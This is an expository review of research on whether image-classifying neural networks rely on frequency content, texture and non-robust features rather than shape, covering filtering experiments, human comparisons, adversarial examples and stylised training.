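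Harsher filters lead to the same conclusion. When Krishnamachari and colleagues filtered CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 5, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 18.6% of them correctly, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. A ResNet-50 trained with a penalty on sensitivity to the higher frequencies classified 78.3% of the same images correctly, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unfiltered images, from 94.9% to 87.1%.

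### What the gap says about abstract features

The excess error is good evidence that networks depend on the frequency content of their training images. Jo and Bengio draw a stronger conclusion, that deep networks "are not actually learning high level abstractions". Whether this follows depends on how filtering the images affects a network.

Deleting waves with a fixed mask is the same operation as sliding a fixed set of weights across the image. The row of pixels 9, 4, 3, 4 from the background section became 8, 5, 2, 5 when its fastest wave was deleted. The same result comes from replacing each pixel by three quarters of its own value, plus a quarter of each neighbour, minus a quarter of the pixel two places away, with the row treated as a loop. The first pixel, for example, becomes

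$$\tfrac34\cdot 9+\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac14\cdot 4-\tfrac14\cdot 3=8$$

Jo and Bengio's filters work in the same way but with more weights. Each is a linear convolution that is the same for every image, so a single convolutional layer with large enough kernels could apply it, apart from differences in how the image borders are treated.

Suppose the radial filter is added as a fixed first layer to the CIFAR-10 network trained on radially filtered images. Filtering an image a second time with the same mask changes nothing, because $M\cdot M=M$. The unfiltered and radially filtered versions of a test image therefore reach the network as the same picture, and its error would be 7.07% on both test sets. The added layer closes the gap without the network learning anything new, so a small gap is not evidence of abstract features.

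A large gap is not evidence against abstract features either. The later layers of an ordinary network may respond to something as abstract as the outline of a horse, but they depend on early layers whose weights were fitted to sharp images. If blurring changes the early layers' outputs enough, the later layers will receive unfamiliar input, and the network may misclassify the image even if those layers detect the outline in sharp images. Researchers could test this explanation by retraining only the first layers on filtered images and keeping the rest fixed. If most of the accuracy came back, the later layers must already have contained usable features.

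Arguably, the deleted frequencies also carry information about shape. A sharp outline contains waves of all frequencies, so a filter that removes the high ones blurs an object's shape as well as its texture. At 11 cycles across a 32-pixel image, one cycle is about three pixels wide, and the legs of a small horse may be narrower than that. A network that recognised horses by crisp outlines would therefore also lose accuracy under the radial filter. If people could still recognise the blurred horses, the network would be generalising narrowly, but because it depended on sharp outlines, not because it failed to use shape.

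Larger images make that problem less severe, because parts of objects cover more pixels. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels. Its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 77.2% when they removed waves with more than 37 cycles per image (about 6 pixels per cycle), and to 54.2% when they removed those with more than 20 (about 11 pixels per cycle). Filtering therefore lowers accuracy on larger images too, though the loss at the milder setting is less than half as large as on CIFAR-10.

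### Whether people still recognise the objects

The argument depends on people being able to recognise the filtered images, which Jo and Bengio support only with sample pictures and an indirect argument. Networks trained on filtered images came within one or two percentage points of the best accuracy on unfiltered ones, and Jo and Bengio take this as a sign that the two versions are perceptually close. But if networks and people recognise objects by different means, as the hypothesis implies, a network's accuracy is a poor measure of what people can see.

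Jo and Bengio also raised recognisability as an objection to an earlier experiment. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives, in which a pixel of brightness $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes $1-b$. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of their deepest network fell from 84.01% to 47.88%. On German traffic signs, a similar network fell from 98.54% to 12.66%, where random guessing would give about 4%. Jo and Bengio replied that people are also known to find negatives harder to recognise, and that networks with 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 were out of date.

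Hosseini and colleagues answer the first objection, at least for traffic signs. They asked ten people to match signs to a chart of the 43 classes, without telling them that some would be negatives. Accuracy was 98.48% on ordinary colour pictures and 97.31% on their negatives, a loss of about one percentage point, compared with 86 for the network. The chart made the task easier than naming an object from memory. They ran no such test for CIFAR-10, whose animals may be harder to recognise in negative than simple geometric signs.

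Negatives are also a useful complement to the filters because they don't change the strength of the waves. Replacing $b$ by $1-b$ swaps the light and dark stripes of every wave and changes the average brightness. Apart from that average, a negative has the same power spectrum as the original. Networks still fail on negatives, so the surface statistics they depend on must include more than the power at each frequency.

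Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, made the kind of comparison missing from Jo and Bengio's paper. They showed photographs distorted in twelve ways to people in a laboratory and to three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories such as "dog" or "truck". Three to six people took part in each experiment, and participants gave 82,880 answers in total.

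People and networks did about equally well when the researchers removed or altered the colours. People were more accurate under all the other distortions, and clearly so under high-pass filtering, added noise, rotation and low-pass filtering, which blurs the image much as Jo and Bengio's radial mask does. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks increasingly gave the same few answers. One network labelled nearly every very noisy picture a bottle, while people's mistakes were spread across the categories.

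Geirhos and colleagues found that networks lost more accuracy from blur than people did, which supports Jo and Bengio on the point where their evidence was weakest. The finding does not establish how many of Jo and Bengio's own filtered images people would recognise, because Geirhos and colleagues used greyscale photographs more than 200 pixels wide and a filter that weakens high frequencies gradually instead of cutting them off at a fixed radius. Measuring the human error rate on Jo and Bengio's thumbnails would answer that question.

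One of the twelve distortions helps test the idea that networks recognise a class by its frequency content. The researchers replaced each image's amplitudes with the average over all the test images and kept its phases. This removes the differences in amplitude from which Torralba and Oliva had predicted the contents of a scene, but leaves the average spectrum unchanged. People again did better than the networks, but only slightly. The networks seem to have relied on those differences only slightly more than people did, so their much larger disadvantage on blurred images probably has another cause, such as the loss of fine edges and textures.

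### Whether training on filtered images helps

Training on all three versions reduced the CIFAR-10 gap to 1.88 points and brought the error on each version to within half a point of the specialised network's. Jo and Bengio thought it far more likely that the jointly trained network had acquired a "superficial robustness" to the particular statistics in its training set than that it had learned more abstract features. They compared this with adversarial training, where adding adversarial examples to the training images makes a network more resistant to examples made in the same way, but not to adversarial examples in general. They expected some further change to the images to open a new gap.

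The opposite reading is that the fault lay in the data. A network of the same design, trained by the same method, reached nearly the best accuracy on all three versions with a single set of weights. If nothing in training pushed the ordinary network to ignore the high frequencies, because they were always present and helped to predict the label, its failure on blurred images came from its training data and not from a general inability to learn objects. Jo and Bengio's position also has a logical problem, because they count a large gap as evidence for their hypothesis but do not count a small gap as evidence against it. They did not report a test of the combined network on a new kind of distortion, which could have supported either reading.

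Their grid does include a related test, in which networks trained on one filter were tested on the other. Training on radially filtered CIFAR-10 images raised the error on randomly filtered ones from the ordinary network's 11.26% to 17.09%, and training on randomly filtered images raised the error on radially filtered ones from 23.37% to 34.19%. Error rose in all eight comparisons, including those on SVHN and with the shallower networks, which favours Jo and Bengio's reading.

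Geirhos and colleagues found much the same in 2018 with stronger distortions and larger images. They trained copies of a ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one distortion. The copies did better than people on their own distortions, but this training did not generally help with other distortions and sometimes made performance on them worse. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was at chance level on images with uniform noise, which adds a small random amount to every pixel. Two more networks trained on all the distortions but one, with salt-and-pepper noise left out for one network and uniform noise for the other. On the noise left out, they were right 11% to 14% of the time, compared with about 6% by guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

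Hosseini and colleagues found something similar with milder changes. When they added shifted and mirrored copies of the MNIST digits to the training set, accuracy on ordinary test digits stayed at about 99%, but accuracy on negatives fell from 34.65% to 12.38%.

Later experiments found that training on noise can somewhat improve accuracy on other corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with random noise added to half of the images. They then tested it on ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted ImageNet pictures. Accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions, none of which are noise, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, and accuracy on clean images barely changed. Rusak and colleagues found that the strength of the noise was crucial, and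 pointed out that the 2018 study had used far stronger noise. Their further training also still included clean images, whereas most of the 2018 networks were trained on few or none.

The improvement is modest. The original network classified 76.1% of clean images correctly. These corruptions lowered its accuracy by 33.8 points, and noise training recovered 4.8 of them. Noise training also does not help with every filter. In Krishnamachari and colleagues' experiments, training with weaker noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy on radially filtered CIFAR-10 images from 78.1% to 84.4% at a radius of 11, but on the ImageNet classes it lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 36.7% at a radius of 20.

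*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the human comparison, reports a clearer case of robustness carrying over to new distortions. Three networks trained without labels on randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred pictures did unusually well on images with uniform noise, low contrast or only high frequencies, none of which they had been trained on. Ordinary labelled training with the same changes worked just as well, so the choice of training images was responsible. Jo and Bengio were right that robustness to one filter need not extend to another, but the later results show that it sometimes does, depending on the kind and strength of the changes, and that their general pessimism about augmentation was too strong.

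The 2021 study also compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including blurred and noisy photographs, sketches and silhouettes. By then, the best models matched or exceeded people on most of the sets, though they still tended to fail on different images than people did. The size of the training set had the largest effect. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images, instead of about one million, were far more accurate on the altered images than those of 2018. Collections of that size probably include many blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs, so some of the test images may have been more familiar to these networks than to networks trained on ImageNet alone.

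## Image frequencies and adversarial examples

Jo and Bengio filtered each dataset at a single radius, so their experiment could not show which frequencies a network depends on most. Later researchers examined the spectrum one frequency band at a time. Others investigated whether adversarial examples, the failures that had prompted Jo and Bengio's work, come from predictive patterns in the data or from defects of particular networks.

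### Adding one wave at a time

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added waves to images instead of deleting them. Let $U_{ij}$ be an image that contains only the wave at position $(i,j)$ of the Fourier transform, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. For a test image $X$, the altered image is

$$\tilde X_{ij}=X+r\,v\,U_{ij}$$

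where $v$ sets the strength of the wave and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. The researchers measured a network's error rate on many images altered with the same wave, repeated this for every wave, and plotted the error rates as a grid of colours with the lowest frequency in the centre. They call the plot a Fourier heat map.

The CIFAR-10 tests used waves of strength 4. In a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, such a wave changes a typical pixel by 4/32, or an eighth of the range from black to white, so a person would see faint stripes. A network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet had the same weakness. Somewhat stronger waves at certain frequencies reduced its accuracy to below 10%, although the researchers judged the objects still recognisable.

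A heat map measures sensitivity, which is related to reliance but not the same. The waves in photographs get weaker as their frequency rises, roughly as 1/f. Relative to what photographs normally contain, an added wave of fixed strength is therefore about 16 times as large at 16 cycles as at one cycle. Training images also contain many slow changes in brightness, which a network has to learn to tolerate, but few strong, regular stripes. A network could therefore fail on added high frequencies because they are unfamiliar, even if it made little use of the high frequencies in ordinary photographs.

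To test whether high frequencies are useful, Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was above 30% with only low frequencies, which left pictures that looked like simple globs of colour. It could exceed 50% with only high frequencies, although the content was almost invisible to people until the researchers amplified it. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain a good deal of information about the class, so a network can lower its training error by using both.

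### What noise training and adversarial training change

The heat maps suggest why training on noise helps with some distortions and not with others. Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on images with added random noise and one given adversarial training. Both treatments made the network far less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the very lowest.

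If this is a shift in reliance towards low frequencies, the two treated networks should do better when a corruption mainly affects high frequencies and worse when it mainly affects low ones. The researchers checked this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. They added a fourth network with a fixed low-pass filter in front of it, which kept only 225 of the 1,024 entries of the transform. A selection of the results, in percent correct, averaged over five strengths of each corruption:

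| Test images | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

Noise and blur mostly change the high frequencies, while fog and low contrast mostly change the low ones. The filtered network is the most informative comparison because it cannot use high frequencies, and it improves and worsens on the same corruptions as the two treated networks.

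The low-contrast result is weaker evidence than it looks, because adversarial training lowers accuracy by 5 points on low-contrast images but by 9 on clean ones. Relative to their own accuracy on clean images, the adversarially trained network loses 10 points on low-contrast images and the ordinary network loses 14. Fog is a clearer case, since the adversarially trained network loses 15 points and the ordinary network loses 6.

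Yin and colleagues tested their own account and found that frequency does not explain everything. They trained a network on noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption. The heat map improved at low frequencies, as expected, but accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Two changes with the same average spectrum can evidently affect a network quite differently. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the content of natural images is at low frequencies.

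The trade-off is also avoidable. AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on clean images, raised average accuracy on the corruptions from 77% to 86%, and accuracy on fog and low contrast to 95%. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes, so these gains did not come from training on the test corruptions.

### Predictions that follow invisible detail

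The heat maps do not show what a network does with the fine detail in an ordinary photograph. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12, close to the 11 that Jo and Bengio had used. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost like the original and the high-frequency part looks mostly black. The researchers then gave both parts to a ResNet-18 trained on whole images, and showed eight test images for which it classified the whole image and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part.

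These eight images are not typical. Wang, the paper's lead author, gives the number of such images as about 600 in a 2020 blog post with the same title as the paper, *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*. If all of them come from the test set of 10,000, the network behaved this way on about 6% of it. Jo and Bengio's ordinary network classified about 77% of radially filtered images correctly, so the low frequencies are enough for most images.

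The blog post also states the claim more carefully. Wang argues that networks have no incentive to learn the low frequencies alone, and denies that they have any inherent tendency to pick up high ones. People label an image by what they can see, but in a finite dataset some of the invisible detail will be correlated with those labels, and a network can lower its training loss by using either the visible or the invisible features. This is the case of two predictive cues from the section on training error. It is a weaker claim than that of Jo and Bengio, who wrote of a tendency to learn surface regularities *as opposed to* abstractions.

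Two further experiments support the weaker version. The first followed a network during training. After a single pass through the images it already classified about 40% of the training images correctly when only the frequencies up to radius 4 remained, and it picked up the finer detail later. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise, it learned almost nothing from those low frequencies alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the coarse layout comes first because it is the better guide to labels that people have chosen. (This concerns the frequencies in an image. As *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) points out, researchers also speak of the frequency of the function a network computes, meaning how rapidly its output changes with its input, and that is a separate matter.)

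In the second experiment they trained networks on only part of the spectrum and tested them on whole images. Networks trained on frequencies up to radius 12 scored 75.2%, while those trained on frequencies above radius 12 scored 10.0%, which is chance, despite a training accuracy of 98%. The researchers concluded that low frequencies generalise much better. That is probably true, but the second figure exaggerates the difference, because the test images contained strong low frequencies that were absent from these networks' training images. When Yin and colleagues filtered the test images in the same way as the training images, the high frequencies proved useful.

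### Which frequencies matter most

A radius of 11 or 12 is a somewhat arbitrary place to divide an image. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) divided the spectrum into rings that each held the same share of what they call energy, using five rings for small images and ten for larger ones. They deleted one ring at a time from the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. They tested three families of convolutional network on four datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN, a set of faces, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones.

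On the two datasets that Jo and Bengio had used, the results resemble theirs. The most damaging rings to delete were the third and fourth of the five on CIFAR-10, and the second and third on SVHN. On the larger pictures, of animals and faces, the lower frequencies tended to matter more. Abello and colleagues found "no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias" and thought that "mid-frequency" would be a better name for what they saw. The pattern varied much more between datasets than between networks, and network depth had hardly any effect. They took this as a sign that the cause lies mainly in the data, which agrees with Wang's denial of a built-in tendency.

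They did find one regularity on all four datasets. Deleting middle and high frequencies reduced accuracy the most relative to how much it changed the pixels. This is partly because they drew the rings by adding up the amplitudes of the waves rather than their squares, so the outer rings contain less power than the inner ones and deleting them changes the pixels less. The finding still bears on adversarial examples, since an attacker wants the largest effect for the smallest change.

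The study has two weaknesses as a measure of reliance on surface statistics. Abello and colleagues did not train networks on the filtered images, so we cannot subtract the loss from missing information, though this was possible with Jo and Bengio's grid. They also note that the most damaging deletions on SVHN can make a digit hard for people to read.

### Frequency shortcuts on ImageNet

Rings treat all classes and all directions alike, but a network may recognise a zebra by one small set of waves and a ship by another. Finding such a set is difficult because the number of possible combinations is astronomical. An earlier method deleted one frequency at a time, which ignores combinations, and would have taken nearly a year of computing on the full ImageNet. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reduced this to about nine days with a search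 that goes from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the spectrum into large patches, 56 entries on a side. Pick 60% of the patches at random, and repeat this to get many candidate subsets.
2. Filter a sample of training images so that only the frequencies in one candidate remain, and measure the trained network's loss on each class. Do this for every candidate.
3. For each class, keep the candidates with the lowest loss.
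4. Divide these into smaller patches, again pick 60% at random, and repeat.

After six rounds, the last with patches of 2 by 2 entries, the method returns the best subset for each class. Since each round keeps 60% of what was left, the subset contains about $0.6^6$, or 5%, of the spectrum. The researchers count a class as a shortcut class if the network correctly classifies more than a chosen share of that class's test images from the subset alone.

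With that share set at 90%, "window screen" was the only shortcut class for a ResNet-18. The network recognised 66% of window screens in full images and 94% in images missing 95% of their frequencies. A ResNet-50 behaved similarly, as did a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how much each should influence the others, instead of sliding filters across the image. The researchers infer that these networks identify the class mainly by a simple pattern, presumably the mesh, and have learned little else about it.

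The 94% may have another explanation, because it covers only pictures of window screens and does not measure false alarms. If keeping a few groups of frequencies makes every photograph look like mesh, the network might also answer "window screen" for a filtered picture of a dog. This is worth checking because of a result from a smaller experiment with ten classes. A network that had learned "Siamese cat" but not "tabby cat" gave the expected answer, "Siamese cat", for 27% of unfiltered pictures of tabby cats and for 89% of the same pictures filtered with the Siamese-cat subset. The subset may capture what the network uses to recognise cats, or the filter may push the network towards that answer. Applying each class's filter to pictures of the other classes would distinguish between these explanations.

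The researchers then compared how well networks classified shortcut classes and other classes on new kinds of images. Networks did better on the shortcut classes in newly collected photographs and in the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C. They did worse on the shortcut classes in ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions, and about equally well on both groups in hand-drawn sketches. Most of the shortcuts correspond to textures, which are still present in a noisy photograph but not in a cartoon.

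These comparisons are between different classes, so the shortcut classes may do better on photographs simply because they are easier. That cannot explain why they do worse than the other classes on renditions, so this reversal is the study's strongest evidence that frequency shortcuts affect generalisation.

Networks that relied on shortcuts could still learn other features. Of the four networks tested, a compact transformer called CCT had the most shortcut classes. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was almost the same as ResNet-50's (80.6% against 80.1%), but it did much better on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%). For its strongest shortcut classes, CCT was more accurate on full images than on images containing only the shortcut frequencies, so it must have used more than the shortcut. These results support Jo and Bengio's hypothesis by confirming that networks trained on a large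 dataset, including ones that are not convolutional, use small sets of frequencies. They also count partly against it, because CCT used other features as well.

All four networks were also more robust on shortcut classes to a single-step adversarial attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio attribute this to adversarial noise hardly disturbing textures. Again, the classes may just have been easier, but the result fits poorly with the assumption that adversarial weakness and reliance on surface statistics are the same thing.

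### Training on adversarial examples with the wrong labels

Adversarial examples led Jo and Bengio to suspect that networks rely on surface statistics. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of this inference in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

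$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ of small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so ERM makes no distinction between the two kinds. Whether real photographs contain non-robust features that are good enough to matter is an empirical question, and Ilyas and colleagues answered it with the following procedure:

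1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent, within a small limit, until the classifier answers "cat". To a person the picture still shows a dog.
4. Label the altered picture "cat", and do the same with all the other training images.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and their new labels.
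6. Test it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the images in the new training set look mislabelled. The researchers made two versions of the set. In one, they chose each target label at random, so what a person sees in the picture is nearly useless for predicting the label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, which might label every dog "cat" and every cat "deer".

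| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is the more surprising of the two, because under that rule the visible content of a training image perfectly predicts a label that is wrong. A network that had learned only to call dogs "cats" would get almost every test image wrong. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned patterns that the alterations added, and those patterns must also occur in unaltered pictures of cats.

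This result is better evidence for one part of Jo and Bengio's account than their own experiment. Accuracy on filtered images can fall for several reasons, but here the networks succeed on ordinary test images by using cues that people cannot see, so good test scores can come at least partly from such cues. The result does not show how much these cues contribute to the accuracy of a normally trained network, whose training images contain visible and invisible cues that agree. It also does not show that such a network lacks more abstract features.

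Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Both have learned from similar data, so they respond to the same invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

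Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He changed step 3 so that the altered picture had to fool one network while a group of similar networks still gave the original answer. A new network trained on these pictures learned nothing about real images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. With ordinary adversarial examples, accuracy was 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for the fixed rule, not far from the original figures. With Nakkiran's kind, it was 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance.

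Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but answer that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable, whatever other weaknesses it has. The inference from adversarial examples to reliance on surface statistics still depends on how common each type is, because a quirk of one network is little evidence about the regularities of the dataset.

Crawford and colleagues estimated the proportions. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in the random seed, and compared the average output of these four on the original and the altered picture. They divided the difference by the typical difference between two genuine images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the other networks, too, respond as if the class had changed, and a value near 0 means that the attack exploited a bug in one network. For an ordinary ResNet-50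 on CIFAR-10 they found:

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a value below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest successful attacks mostly exploit bugs, while larger ones, which are still very hard to see, almost always work through features that the networks share. So the attacks that seem most damning to people, because the tiniest change alters the answer, reveal the least about what networks learn from data.

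The two types also respond differently to image changes and training methods. After random shifts, small rotations and changes of colour, ordinary adversarial examples were still classified as the attacker intended 95% of the time, but 86% of the Nakkiran type went back to their original class. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not increase the size of the change needed to alter the shared features, whereas adversarial training increased it about fourfold.

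The measure depends on the assumption that networks with different seeds learn the same features. They learn different features in some of the cases that D'Amour and colleagues call underspecified, and a real pattern that only one network had learned would then count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when results vary a lot between training runs. They regard the two types as ends of a continuum.

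### Whether the invisible features are surface statistics

Even when an attack does exploit features of the data, these need not be surface statistics of the kind Jo and Bengio had in mind. They need not be high frequencies either, although this has been proposed. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial changes for an ordinary network were spread fairly evenly across frequencies, with far more high-frequency content than a photograph has. For an adversarially trained network, the changes were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images. Attackers can therefore find low-frequency changes when high-frequency ones no longer work. Because the ordinary network was sensitive at nearly every frequency, Yin and colleagues expected that removing high frequencies, for instance by JPEG compression, would not protect it against an attacker who adapts.

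Wang, Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining network filters. They found that the first-layer filters of an adversarially trained network are smoother than those of an ordinary one, with smaller differences between neighbouring weights. Smooth filters respond less to high frequencies, so smoothing an ordinary network's filters should remove its vulnerability if high frequencies are the only cause. They smoothed the filters by adding to each weight the sum of its neighbours. Accuracy under a strong attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, compared with 40.3% for the adversarially trained network, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. They therefore describe high-frequency signals as one of several causes of adversarial vulnerability.

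In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features should be called features, arguing that a useful feature should be useful for more than one way of learning. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they built two versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the network had to match differently altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with natural images. In the worst of the four cases, the robust features kept 79% of the normal accuracy and the non-robust ones 31%.

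Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. Some of the difference was to be expected, because a network that has to reconstruct pixels gains little from very faint patterns. The finding is a weaker objection to Jo and Bengio, whose claim was about networks trained with labels, than to Ilyas and colleagues. A cue that helps those networks but is of little use for other purposes fits Jo and Bengio's description of a superficial regularity rather well.

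Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose an explanation that would be a more serious problem for the inference. They distinguish patterns unrelated to a picture's meaning from small but highly predictive parts of something meaningful, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. A network that responds strongly to faint traces of whiskers would be easy to attack, because an attacker could add or remove them by slightly changing a few pixels. Its features would be non-robust by the definition above. But whiskers are part of the cat, unlike the grass behind it, so a network that relied on them would have learned something about cats, even if it gave them far more weight than a person would.

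## Texture and shape

Texture, which people can see, is the most familiar surface statistic. Grey, wrinkled skin is a good predictor of the label "elephant", but people can still recognise a glass elephant by its shape. Because frequency filters degrade both cues, researchers in the late 2010s began to use images in which texture and shape indicate different labels.

### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) started with two sets of pictures in 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. One set contained 160 photographs of objects on a white background. The other contained 48 textures, such as a close-up of animal skin. The researchers define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture packed with bottles counts as a texture but a single bottle does not. They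 used only pictures that all four convolutional networks in the study classified correctly.

They then combined the pictures by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. The method adjusts the pixels until the responses inside a trained convolutional network match the layout of the first picture and the overall statistics of the second. One result was a cat with elephant skin. The full test has 1,280 such images, 80 for each category.

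Let $n_s$ be the number of images for which a person or network gives the class of the shape, and $n_t$ the number for which the answer is the class of the texture. Then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match an image's shape or its texture. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither cue. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

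The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain little or no texture. But these pictures look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks may have done poorly because the pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers preferred the cue-conflict images because these images have statistics closer to those of natural photographs.

Shape bias measures which cue determines a model's answer when shape and texture disagree, but the other cue may still influence the model. In the earlier example with ships and horses, the best possible model has a shape bias of zero, even though it gives shape three quarters as much weight as texture.

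### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet to test whether the networks' reliance on texture came from their design or their training data. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the class but left most outlines recognisable. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so a network with the standard design can classify by shape.

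The two kinds of training also transferred very differently. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Training images | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The network trained on stylised images did better on ordinary photographs than on new stylised pictures, even though it had never trained on a photograph. Similarly, Jo and Bengio's networks that trained on blurred images did better on sharp ones. In both cases, the new test images contained a cue that the training images lacked, and this did little harm to accuracy. However, stylised training gave lower accuracy on ImageNet than ordinary training, 60.2% compared with 76.1% by the stricter top-1 measure, which counts only the highest-scoring class.

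The stylised network was more accurate than the ordinary one under almost every distortion, including noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. The exception was low-pass filtering, which reduced its accuracy more than the ordinary network's. The researchers suggest that paintings contain too much high-frequency detail and that the network depended on sharp edges. This supports the earlier doubt about Jo and Bengio's experiment, since a large loss of accuracy from blurring does not necessarily mean that a network relies on texture.

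### Recognition from small patches

In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge tested how well a network can classify ImageNet images without using whole shapes. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which each local output depends on only a small square patch of the image. The network adds up the evidence from all the patches regardless of their position, so it cannot use any spatial arrangement larger than a patch.

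Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, list the top-1 accuracies of these networks, and Geirhos and colleagues give their top-5 accuracies on both ordinary and stylised images:

| Network | Top-1, ImageNet | Top-5, ImageNet | Top-5, trained and tested on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 46.4% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 58.7% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
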